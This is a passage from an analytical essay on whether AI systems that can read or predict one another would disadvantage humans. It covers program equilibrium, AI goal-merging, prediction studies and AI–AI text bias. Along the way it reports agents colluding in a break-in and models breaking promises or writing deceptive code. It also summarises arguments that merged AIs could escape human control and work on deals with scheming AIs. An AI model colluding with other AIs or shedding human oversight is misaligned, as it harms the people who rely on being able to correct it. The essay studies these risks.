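If the second company cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the second company defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the second company is in the same position. Two self-interested companies that deal with each other only once therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

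Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

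Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in games with any number of players, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others turned against them. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. If the others could force a player down to almost nothing, that player might end up with that little even though nobody has broken an agreement.

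Requiring identical programs is also very restrictive, because one extra space in the code would end cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn that a world of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. They propose a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

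It is not obvious what two FairBots would do, since each needs a proof about the other. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate:

1. If a proof existed that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate.
2. The programs can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a formal system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove the claim inside it, in this case that both cooperate.
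4. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need to share any code, or even a programming language.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. An AI system might use the same method with a person whose brain it could not inspect, if it could predict that person well enough.

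### How these programs would treat a stranger

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other side will cooperate. A person has no source code to base such a proof on, so FairBot would defect even against someone completely honest. A designer who wanted to treat people better might instead write a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs of both kinds and found that even single games between them had surprising outcomes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, established that when the two kinds meet, the suspicious program defects and the trusting program cooperates. With the payoffs above, the suspicious program scores 5 and the trusting program scores 0. Two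 trusting programs also do badly, because they defect against each other.

This is bad for people because competition could eliminate the programs that give strangers the benefit of the doubt, though it might not. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they tried with fully readable code ended in complete cooperation. In most of them, a program that always cooperates survived alongside the suspicious one, because by then no programs were left that would exploit it.

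Being readable does not guarantee good treatment either. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes an opportunity by cooperating with a program that always cooperates. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A perfectly transparent person who could never refuse or retaliate would therefore get a payoff of 0 against it. In games of this kind, transparency helps only those who have something to withhold, and people lose that when AI replaces their work.

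### Merging goals

AI systems might be able to cooperate even more closely than this by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them with two companies that can trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to manage staff whose interests differ from its own. Two AI systems could avoid that too by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they own to it. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than establishing what code an existing system is running.

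For example, one AI system might value only telescopes and another only particle accelerators. If they merged with equal weights, the new system would give telescopes and accelerators a value of one half each. It would give people no value unless one of the original systems had valued them or people had bargained for a share before the merger. People could not merge as the AI systems did, because nobody can rewrite a human brain to pursue an agreed goal.

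Dai develops the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines, like pensioners retired to a foreign country, if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replies that merged systems would not need laws among themselves, and so would have no reason of their own to maintain the laws that people relied on. This argument bears directly on premise 4.

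Dai also argues that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not. Human control would then make an AI system a less attractive partner for other AI systems, and its owners might come under pressure to give up that control.

Merging is still speculative. Today's language models have no explicit formula for their goals to average. Two systems might also fail to agree on how much weight each goal should get, or one might keep a hidden copy of itself that still pursued its old goal. Dai expected that a society of AI systems might merge into one, but noted that minds that could only modify themselves might need a trusted third party to check the changes. The last two groups to merge would have no third party left.

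### The price of being opaque

Opacity may only make someone a more expensive partner, without shutting them out completely. Suppose an AI system is choosing between two partners. A verified AI partner yields 3 for certain. A person keeps the deal with probability 0.8, and the system gets nothing if they break it. If the deal with the person is worth 3 + *x* when kept, the system prefers the person only if

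0.8 × (3 + *x*) > 3

which means that *x* must be more than 0.75. The person has to offer 25 per cent more than the AI partner. If the chance of keeping the deal were 0.95, they would need to offer only about 0.16 extra, but at 0.5 they would need to offer another 3.

The translator could cover the 0.75 by working for a lower fee. Her opacity would then lower her pay at first, and would exclude her once the fee no longer covered her rent. She might also offer something no program could match, such as knowledge of her home town's dialect.

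The extra amount a person must offer depends on how much harm a broken deal would do. If a broken deal left the system with a loss of 10 instead of nothing, the person would have to offer 3.25 extra. AI systems might therefore still let people paint the offices of a power station long after refusing to let them operate it.

When an AI system cannot tell honest people from dishonest ones, it asks the honest people for more than it otherwise would. Suppose half of all people always keep their deals and the other half keep them 60 per cent of the time. On average, people keep 80 per cent of their deals, so the system asks everyone for an extra 0.75. If it could tell the two groups apart, it would ask the reliable people for nothing extra and the rest for an extra 2.

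### AI systems are hard to read too

The first step of the argument is doubtful for today's AI systems. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them reveals little about whether the model will keep a promise. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before their theory applies to such systems. Even for their toy programs, searching for a proof would take an impractical amount of computation, so they worked out the outcomes mathematically instead.

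*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read one another's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The programs were so bad at analysing their opponents that the top three were ones that ignored the other side's code and played at random.

An AI system could also show its partner one program and run another. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often an ensemble of several models. Courts may therefore struggle even to establish which AI caused a harm, and a business partner would have the same difficulty establishing which AI made a promise. A person has only one body, which makes it easier to find out who signed a contract and hold them to it.

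Some AI systems have also broken promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, a 2026 study of language models in a contribution game, Alibaba's Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. A person or program that keeps its word 86.7 per cent of the time would have to offer about 0.46 extra in the calculation above.

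However, AI systems may not need to verify each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that had only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removed. The programs also had a caution setting, the minimum probability they required that an opponent was of a kind they would cooperate with.

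With caution at 0.5, full cooperation became possible once the programs had removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty by observing behaviour, or 7 per cent by comparing code. With caution at 0.8, they needed to remove 48 per cent by observing behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. In each case, simulated populations always reached full cooperation at or above the threshold and never below it. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but high transparency also allowed full cooperation under the alternative assumption.

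These results could help people as well as AI systems, because someone who is only partly readable might still be readable enough. But they also suggest that a small difference in transparency could greatly change how a system treats someone. In each simulation, all the programs were equally transparent, so the study does not show how readable programs would treat a less readable minority.

Two copies of the same model might cooperate just because they know they are copies, much like Tennenholtz's identical programs. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, although this seemed against their individual interests. If agents can form a coalition without inspecting each other's code, the difficulty of inspecting code protects people less than it first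 appears to.

### Language models that can read each other's strategies

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models had to predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right for 88 per cent of the programs after the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and for 84 per cent after they had replaced all names with meaningless strings. The models did worse with programs that made random choices.

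In another experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, then revised them after seeing the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive their opponents where it helped. The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes wrote misleading code, but did not score much better than the agents they played against. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

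The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied more on what their opponents had done in earlier rounds. This is encouraging for people, who have no code to show but can build a record of keeping their word. A record is less useful to someone who has just arrived or who only ever makes one deal.

The strategies in Glass's study were short documents in plain English, which a person could also write. One player, the "dictator", decided whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all, and the other player had no say. A language model read both players' documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself.

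A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest, and the strategy that always takes everything came last. Eight of the nine dictators shared with Mirror, but only five shared with the strategy that always shares, which came eighth. One of the dictators that refused to share with that strategy was a "cooperation coalition", which punishes anyone who shares with the selfish.

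Like an AI-dominated world, this game gives one side all the power, but the powerful side changes from round to round, so a dictator who takes everything suffers for it later. With the sum that Glass used, receiving one share made up for giving about five. People who never had a turn as dictator would have nothing to offer in return. The documents were also binding because the language model carried out whatever they said, whereas a person can write a statement of principles and then ignore it.

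### Making human promises credible

People have dealt with strangers for thousands of years without reading their minds. Courts, deposits, insurance and professional licences all make a promise more reliable than the person who makes it. In the earlier calculation, suppose a court orders anyone who breaks a deal to pay the full 3, and collects it 90 per cent of the time. A broken deal is then worth an average of 2.7 to the AI system instead of nothing, and the extra that a person has to offer falls by nine tenths, from 0.75 to 0.075, even though their mind is no easier to read.

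People can also act through organisations. Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. An AI system that could not verify a farmer might be able to verify the rules of a farmers' cooperative. Someone who worked alone, or who had fallen out with every local organisation, would benefit less.

Programs could make some human promises checkable. The translator could put a deposit of 3 into an account controlled by a program, which would pay it to the publisher if a manuscript appeared online before a certain date. The publisher's system could read the program line by line. The deposit would cover the publisher's whole loss, so she would no longer have to offer anything extra. But she would need to have 3 to deposit, so this solution would favour people with savings.

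Even after checking the code, the publisher would have to trust that the program receives accurate information about leaks and that the computer runs the program the publisher inspected. A program can also work exactly as written and still fail to do what people expected. In 2022 the digital currency TerraUSD lost its fixed value of one dollar when confidence in it collapsed, although no bug in its code caused the crash.

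Some researchers are working on how people could make credible promises to AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that have goals of their own but are too weak to take over. People might pay such a system to help make later ones safe, by donating to a foundation that serves its interests. People would have to offer the system better terms because it would be unsure whether they would keep their side of the deal.

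People are hard for AI systems to verify partly because they control much of what the systems see, so an honest offer may look exactly like a trick, according to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that AI companies and other institutions adopt rules that would let models recognise a sincere offer. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which a system behaves safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it afterwards if they can verify that it did. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon, which would not require long-term promises.

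All these proposals depend on people still having something that AI systems want, and on some institution enforcing the deal or at least people keeping it voluntarily. In an AI-dominated world, AI systems might also run the courts. Those courts could still make people's promises credible to AI systems, but people would have less reason to trust the promises they received in return.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

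An AI system that can't verify a person may still be able to predict them. The prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how accurate its predictions would need to be. Suppose the system cooperates if it predicts that the person will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Let *a* be the probability that its prediction is right, whichever choice the person makes.

A person who cooperates gets 3 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, which gives an average of 3*a*. A person who defects gets 1 if the prediction is right and 5 if it is wrong, which gives an average of *a* + 5(1 − *a*), or 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating is better for the person if

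3*a* > 5 − 4*a*

which means that *a* must be more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A fairly good predictor could therefore make honesty pay, even for a selfish person who was dealing with it only once. The person would also need to know how the system worked, because someone who thought it was guessing would still do better by defecting.

### How well AI predicts individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as the interviewee would. The model matched the person's real answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time.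 The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85 per cent.

Models given only basic facts such as a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 71 per cent on the same adjusted scale. The interviews improved accuracy, but the models achieved most of it without them. The interviews also reduced the gap in accuracy between people with different political ideologies from about 12 percentage points to about 8.

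The participants also played economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where their choices are closer to what an AI system would need to predict about a partner. The models predicted these choices less well than the survey answers. Using the interviews gave no clear advantage over using basic facts about a person, although it had helped with the survey.

Accuracy can also be misleading. If 80 people out of 100 keep their promises, a model that predicts "keeps promises" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time but identifies none of the 20 who don't, so a system could not use it to choose between partners.

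A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a large amount of information about one person and answers on that person's behalf. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Detailed personal information helped the twins capture differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they represented.

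The twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate. If AI systems used such predictions to choose whom to deal with, poor people and people with unusual political views might have to offer more to be chosen, because they are harder to predict. Similar errors already cause problems in automated screening.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers made Centaur by training Meta's language model Llama further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They tested it on people whose data it had not seen. For each new choice, Centaur could use the description of the experiment and the person's earlier choices in it.

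Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, but it was still often wrong. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training.

Centaur may also be learning something narrower than how people think. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the descriptions of some experiments with an instruction to always choose a particular letter. A person would have followed the new instruction, but Centaur often went on predicting the usual choices. This suggests that it partly relied on patterns in the data without understanding the task. Most of its training data came from educated people in rich Western countries, and the experiments were short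 and harmless. They involved tasks like choosing between two slot machines, which is very different from deciding whether to break a contract or join a strike.

These studies show that people are only partly opaque to AI. Their evidence comes from models that are old by late 2026, and an institution with access to years of someone's messages and purchases would know much more than it could learn from a two-hour interview. But people change their minds, and those who know about a prediction can deliberately prove it wrong. Even a very accurate prediction would not determine what a person does the way code determines what a program does.

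### Safer partners and easier targets

Better prediction would help reliable people whom AI systems had confused with unreliable ones. In the earlier example, they would no longer have to offer 0.75 extra for deals they were always going to keep. A system that could accurately predict that a recluse was harmless would have no reason to treat them as dangerous. If opacity were the only reason for excluding people, accurate prediction would remove much of the problem.

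The same predictions would expose anyone who really was likely to interfere. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 residents, only opacity protected the ten most disruptive. Opacity can protect people even from correct predictions, since a system might otherwise act against someone for a protest they had not yet decided to hold.

Prediction also makes persuasion easier. Suppose a system's goal is to get someone to drop a complaint, and it has three messages to choose from. If it predicts that the messages have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, it can send the third. A system with no information about the person would have to pick one at random, and would succeed half the time on average. Better predictions of how each person reacts would let a system choose the message that suits each of them.

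Secret ballots show why people sometimes want their choices to be impossible to verify. If voters could prove how they voted, an employer could demand the proof and dismiss anyone who refused. Because voters have no such proof, they can promise the employer anything and still vote as they like. A reliable test of honesty would cause the same problem in other areas of life. Honest people might be glad to take it at first. But once most people had taken it, AI systems could treat a refusal as a reason for suspicion, and people would come under pressure to make themselves easier to predict.

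## AI systems that favour machine-written text

AI systems could put people at a disadvantage just by preferring the way language models write, even if the systems don't try to predict or verify anyone. AI–AI bias is the tendency of language models to choose options described by language models over the same options described by people. This would fit the structural version of the argument, because nobody has to intend the result. For example, if a company asks a chatbot to shortlist suppliers, those who wrote their own proposals might be chosen less often than equally good suppliers who used a language model.

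### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) adapted a method economists use to study discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts (short summaries) of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five language models then wrote their own versions.

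For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list. For the papers, the models were given the full text without its abstract. They were also given a word limit, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For the films, they were given only the title and year, so the human and machine summaries could differ in content as well as style.

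The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions of each item, without being told which was which. They recommended a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Thirteen research assistants, about six for each category, made the same kind of choice, also without knowing who had written each version. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

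| Category | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models often favour a text because of its position, so Laurito and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. This prevents position from creating a false preference, but it can make a real one look weaker. Suppose a model decides 40 of 100 pairs by position alone and chooses the machine-written text in 54 of the other 60, or 90 per cent. Over both orders, it chooses the machine-written text in half of the 40, which brings its overall rate down to 74 per cent.

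### Telling bias from better writing

Laurito and colleagues define bias as the amount by which the models' rate of choosing machine-written text exceeds the human rate, because a high rate alone could mean that the text is better. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the models' rate was 89% and the human rate was 36%, a difference of 53 percentage points. The human judges mostly preferred the human-written descriptions, so they did not recognise whatever led the models to choose the others as a sign of a better product.

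The difference is only 17 points for GPT-4's abstracts, and people preferred the machine-written versions too. In *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study with different figures, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) considered the evidence of discrimination clear for products but inconclusive for papers. A fluent description does not make a product work better, but an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so a reader could reasonably prefer the paper with the clearer abstract. The evidence for films is also weak, because the difference almost disappears for GPT-3.5's text.

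The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Six research assistants don't represent shoppers in general well, and they were not spending their own money. A larger group might well change the human figures, but only a very large change would remove the gap for products.

In the letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggests that the models may respond to superficial style rather than authorship. Yu adds that amateur human writing might be less polished, and that a preference for effective communication may not be prejudice. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that online sellers often hire professional writers and that scientists put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They accept that style may be the cause, through a "halo effect" in which AI-style prose makes the product seem better.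 They argue that if language models are better than people at persuading other models, that is the risk they were studying.

The reply is right that an applicant who loses a contract because of their prose style is no better off than one who loses it for being human. But the remedy depends on the cause, because people can change their style, or have a chatbot do it, much more easily than they can change who they are.

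### A taste that models share

A model might choose machine-written text because it favours its own writing, or because all models favour similar prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by re-analysing 21,828 choices from the original experiment. Each of the five models had judged both its own text and text from the other four, so Żatuchin could compare each model's choices in the two cases.

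On average, models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent of the time. For abstracts, the figures were 60.5 per cent for their own and 61.5 per cent for other models'. The largest difference was for films, at 67.4 per cent against 62.0. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Across the three categories, models preferred their own text by about 2 points, and 17 of the 120 arrangements produced a preference at least that large. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2.

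All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and says the question is relevant to its business, but the calculations use the original team's public data.

These models showed no clear preference for their own text, which counts against the idea that they were favouring themselves. But a preference shared by different models could be worse for people than each model favouring its own text. Suppose a seller offers the same product to five buyers, each using a different model with an 11 per cent chance of choosing her description. She has a 44 per cent chance of at least one sale if the five choices are independent (1 − 0.89⁵), but only 11 per cent if the models always agree. Real models probably fall in between, since they can share a general preference and still disagree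 about particular descriptions.

### Applying for a job

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied 2,245 CVs that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each rewrote the short summary at the top of every CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the CV.

After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models had a "self-preference" of 67 to 82 per cent. This is the probability that a model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the applicant's, so 82 per cent means that it chose its own about 91 per cent of the time. The models tended to choose their own summary even when human judges thought the applicant's was better. The preference was usually smaller, but still present, when a model had only polished the applicant's words.

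Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model picked four CVs from a pool of ten, which held two CVs for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model. Depending on the occupation, candidates with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist. The paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, so these figures may not be relative increases. CVs with human-written summaries did worst in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants do not compete against copies of themselves, so their experience would often matter more than how their summaries were written.

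The researchers attribute the preference to models recognising their own writing, but a taste shared across models would explain their evidence at least as well. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human judgements were used to measure quality, no model significantly favoured its own text over another model's.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026), a University of Zurich audit, used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, in 414,000 evaluations. Each evaluation used the CV alone, the letter alone or both.

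The choice of writing model mattered most when the evaluators had only the letter. The most favoured model then gained 0.45 points on average, but the largest average gain fell to 0.12 when the evaluators also had the CV. Some evaluators also slightly favoured letters they had written, by up to 0.22 points with the CV present. Two small models that applicants could run for free on their own computers came last in both conditions.

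To measure the practical effect, Pagan and colleagues gave all 25 stronger candidates for a job letters written by one model and all 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst pairing, an average of 1.8 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch alone. Ordinary inconsistency in the scores displaced about two more, and did so even when all the candidates used the same model.

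The audit shows that using AI may not protect applicants if the employer's system prefers a different model. It also suggests that this preference comes from a small set of measurable features, which explained almost all of it and most of which applicants could learn to imitate. Evaluators most rewarded letters whose content was close to the job advertisement. Every letter came from a language model, so the audit does not measure discrimination against people who write their own. Pagan and colleagues expect those people to do even worse, but they infer this from the earlier studies of Laurito and Xu.

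### Human and machine papers under newer reviewers

The models that Laurito and Xu tested date from 2024 or earlier. An updated version of *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5.5, released in 2026, to review 100 human-written papers from a large AI conference and machine-written papers on the same topics. The machine-written papers contained invented results, because the system that wrote them predicted what its experiments would find instead of running them. GPT-5.5 still gave them significantly higher scores on average. Other recent models showed the same preference, but human reviewers did not.

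A preference for machine writing is only one possible explanation. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews of 60 conference papers written with AI help and 480 written without it. Fully automated reviews were more lenient than human ones on all papers, and most lenient on the weakest. Suppose an AI reviewer adds two points to weak papers and none to strong ones. If 60 per cent of AI-assisted papers are weak, but only 30 per cent of the others, the average bonus is 1.2 points for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The reviewer would seem to favour AI-assisted papers even if it ignored their authorship and style. Li and colleagues matched papers by topic but not by quality, so leniency towards weak papers might explain part of their result too.

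### When the model knows who wrote the text

In the experiments so far, the models judged unlabelled text. Telling them who wrote it can reverse their preference. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of the two versions matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

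| Labels on the two texts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The effect on models was similar when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Without labels, the models had no preference, so the preference for machine-written text that Laurito and colleagues found in product descriptions does not extend to every kind of writing.

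Newer models seem to respond less consistently to signs of AI authorship. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to score four of the author's own texts under different filenames, such as "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with a human name or no name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points out of 10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effects varied considerably between texts. Models might still react strongly to an explicit label, which is a stronger hint than a filename.

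Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested six AI reviewers on 150 real conference papers, changing only the section in which authors say how they used AI. None of the six significantly penalised papers for disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research. All six gave lower average ratings when AI was said to have done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when an AI agent was said to have planned and run the experiments under human review.

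Models can favour machine-written prose and still be biased against AI authors, because the first bias depends on the wording and the second on information about who wrote it. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it, which would favour machine prose. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have also learned human disapproval of machine creativity from their training.

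Whether style or labels influence the models more depends on the size of each effect. In the Queneau experiment, style hardly mattered, and the models chose GPT-4's text about 20 percentage points less often with correct labels than with none. Laurito and colleagues used no labels. If correct labels had lowered the rate at which models chose GPT-4's product descriptions by the same 20 points, the rate would still have been 69 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because the label effect might be quite different for products.

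Someone who signs a proposal written by a chatbot could benefit from both the machine style and the human name. Someone who writes alone benefits only from the name, and an AI agent that identifies itself benefits only from the style. Rules that require honest labels could therefore help people compete with AI agents that identify themselves, but not with people who conceal their use of AI.

### Recognising the author

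Until recently, models could not easily tell who wrote an unlabelled text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single documents and asked whether a person or an AI had written them. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about the prose 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts.

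The models in the product experiment were therefore probably responding to style without reliably identifying whether a human or an AI had written the text. A current model could sort applicants by whether they wrote their own applications if its instructions or goals gave it a reason to. That might help people, since an employer could ask for letters that applicants had written themselves. It could also harm them if an AI-run company decided to deal only with other AI systems. The ability to recognise human writing is not evidence that models use it to exclude anyone.

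### A charge for access

Losing more often is different from exclusion. A strong enough preference could come close to it, however, once most competitors use AI. Suppose ten equally good translators advertise on a marketplace where AI systems choose between them. Nine use a language model to write their advertisements, and the tenth writes her own. If each machine-written advertisement beats hers 89 times out of 100, as with GPT-4's product descriptions, the odds against her are about 8 to 1 for each rival. If the same odds hold when all ten compete together, her share of the work is

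1 / (1 + 9 × 89/11) ≈ 1.4 per cent

instead of 10 per cent. With 100 jobs a month at 200 dollars each, she would earn about 280 dollars instead of 2,000.

She could recover nearly all of the difference by paying 20 dollars a month for a chatbot. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the price of a writing tool that people need to avoid discrimination. In this example the tax leaves her with most of her income, but it is still unfair. Once all ten translators pay it, each gets the same share of the work as if none of them had, but each is spending 20 dollars a month.

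Her loss would also be smaller if the systems considered more than the advertisement. In the Zurich audit, the effect of the writing model shrank when evaluators could see a CV, and a real buyer's system might look at prices, reviews and past work. Prose style probably matters most when candidates are otherwise hard to tell apart, and in those cases the person choosing also loses least by ignoring one of them.

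The charge would become a barrier if people could not obtain writing that the systems favoured. Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who cannot pay and have to run a small model on their own computer, although many people can use more capable commercial chatbots for free. Laurito and colleagues describe a more speculative future in which companies reserve the best models for their own AI agents. Ordinary people could not then buy the preferred style, and the agents might gradually trade mostly with one another.

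AI systems could also create a barrier if they selected text by its authorship. Desai and colleagues found that models can also judge who came up with a text's ideas, so having a chatbot rewrite a proposal might not disguise its human origin. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99 per cent of the time. A system that accepted only machine-made ideas could therefore still turn most people away. None of these experiments found a model doing this.

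Smaller losses might also accumulate, because someone who loses work has less money for better tools and could then lose more work. Laurito and colleagues warn that people who already face discrimination may be harmed most, since models may partly be reacting to signs of class or nationality that machine prose lacks.

Competition may not be enough to stop employers from rejecting good applicants because of their prose. An employer may never learn that this is happening, and switching models helps little if they all share the same bias. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a CV and to judge only the content, self-preference fell from 79 to 30 per cent for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23 and 30 per cent for the three models they tried, though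 that improvement may come partly from letting weaker models outvote a stronger one.

Employers have a reason to try such remedies as long as they need human workers. If most buyers and sellers in a marketplace were AI agents, it would lose much less by turning people away, and there might be nobody checking whether it did.

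## People whom automated systems misread or flag as abnormal

Governments already use automated systems to check who may collect food and to choose whom the police should question. These systems regularly deal with people who are hard to read or out of the ordinary, so they offer a partial test of premise 3. Because people designed the systems and chose their purposes, the test can show how institutions treat such people, but not how an AI system with its own goals would treat them.

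### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments have to simplify people to administer them. A tax office cannot know a villager as the neighbours do, so it records a name, an address and the size of a field. One of Scott's examples is the permanent surname. Neighbours could identify a man known only as John, William's son, but a tax collector from the capital might find six men with that name. States therefore pushed people to adopt fixed surnames, which made them easier to tax and conscript.

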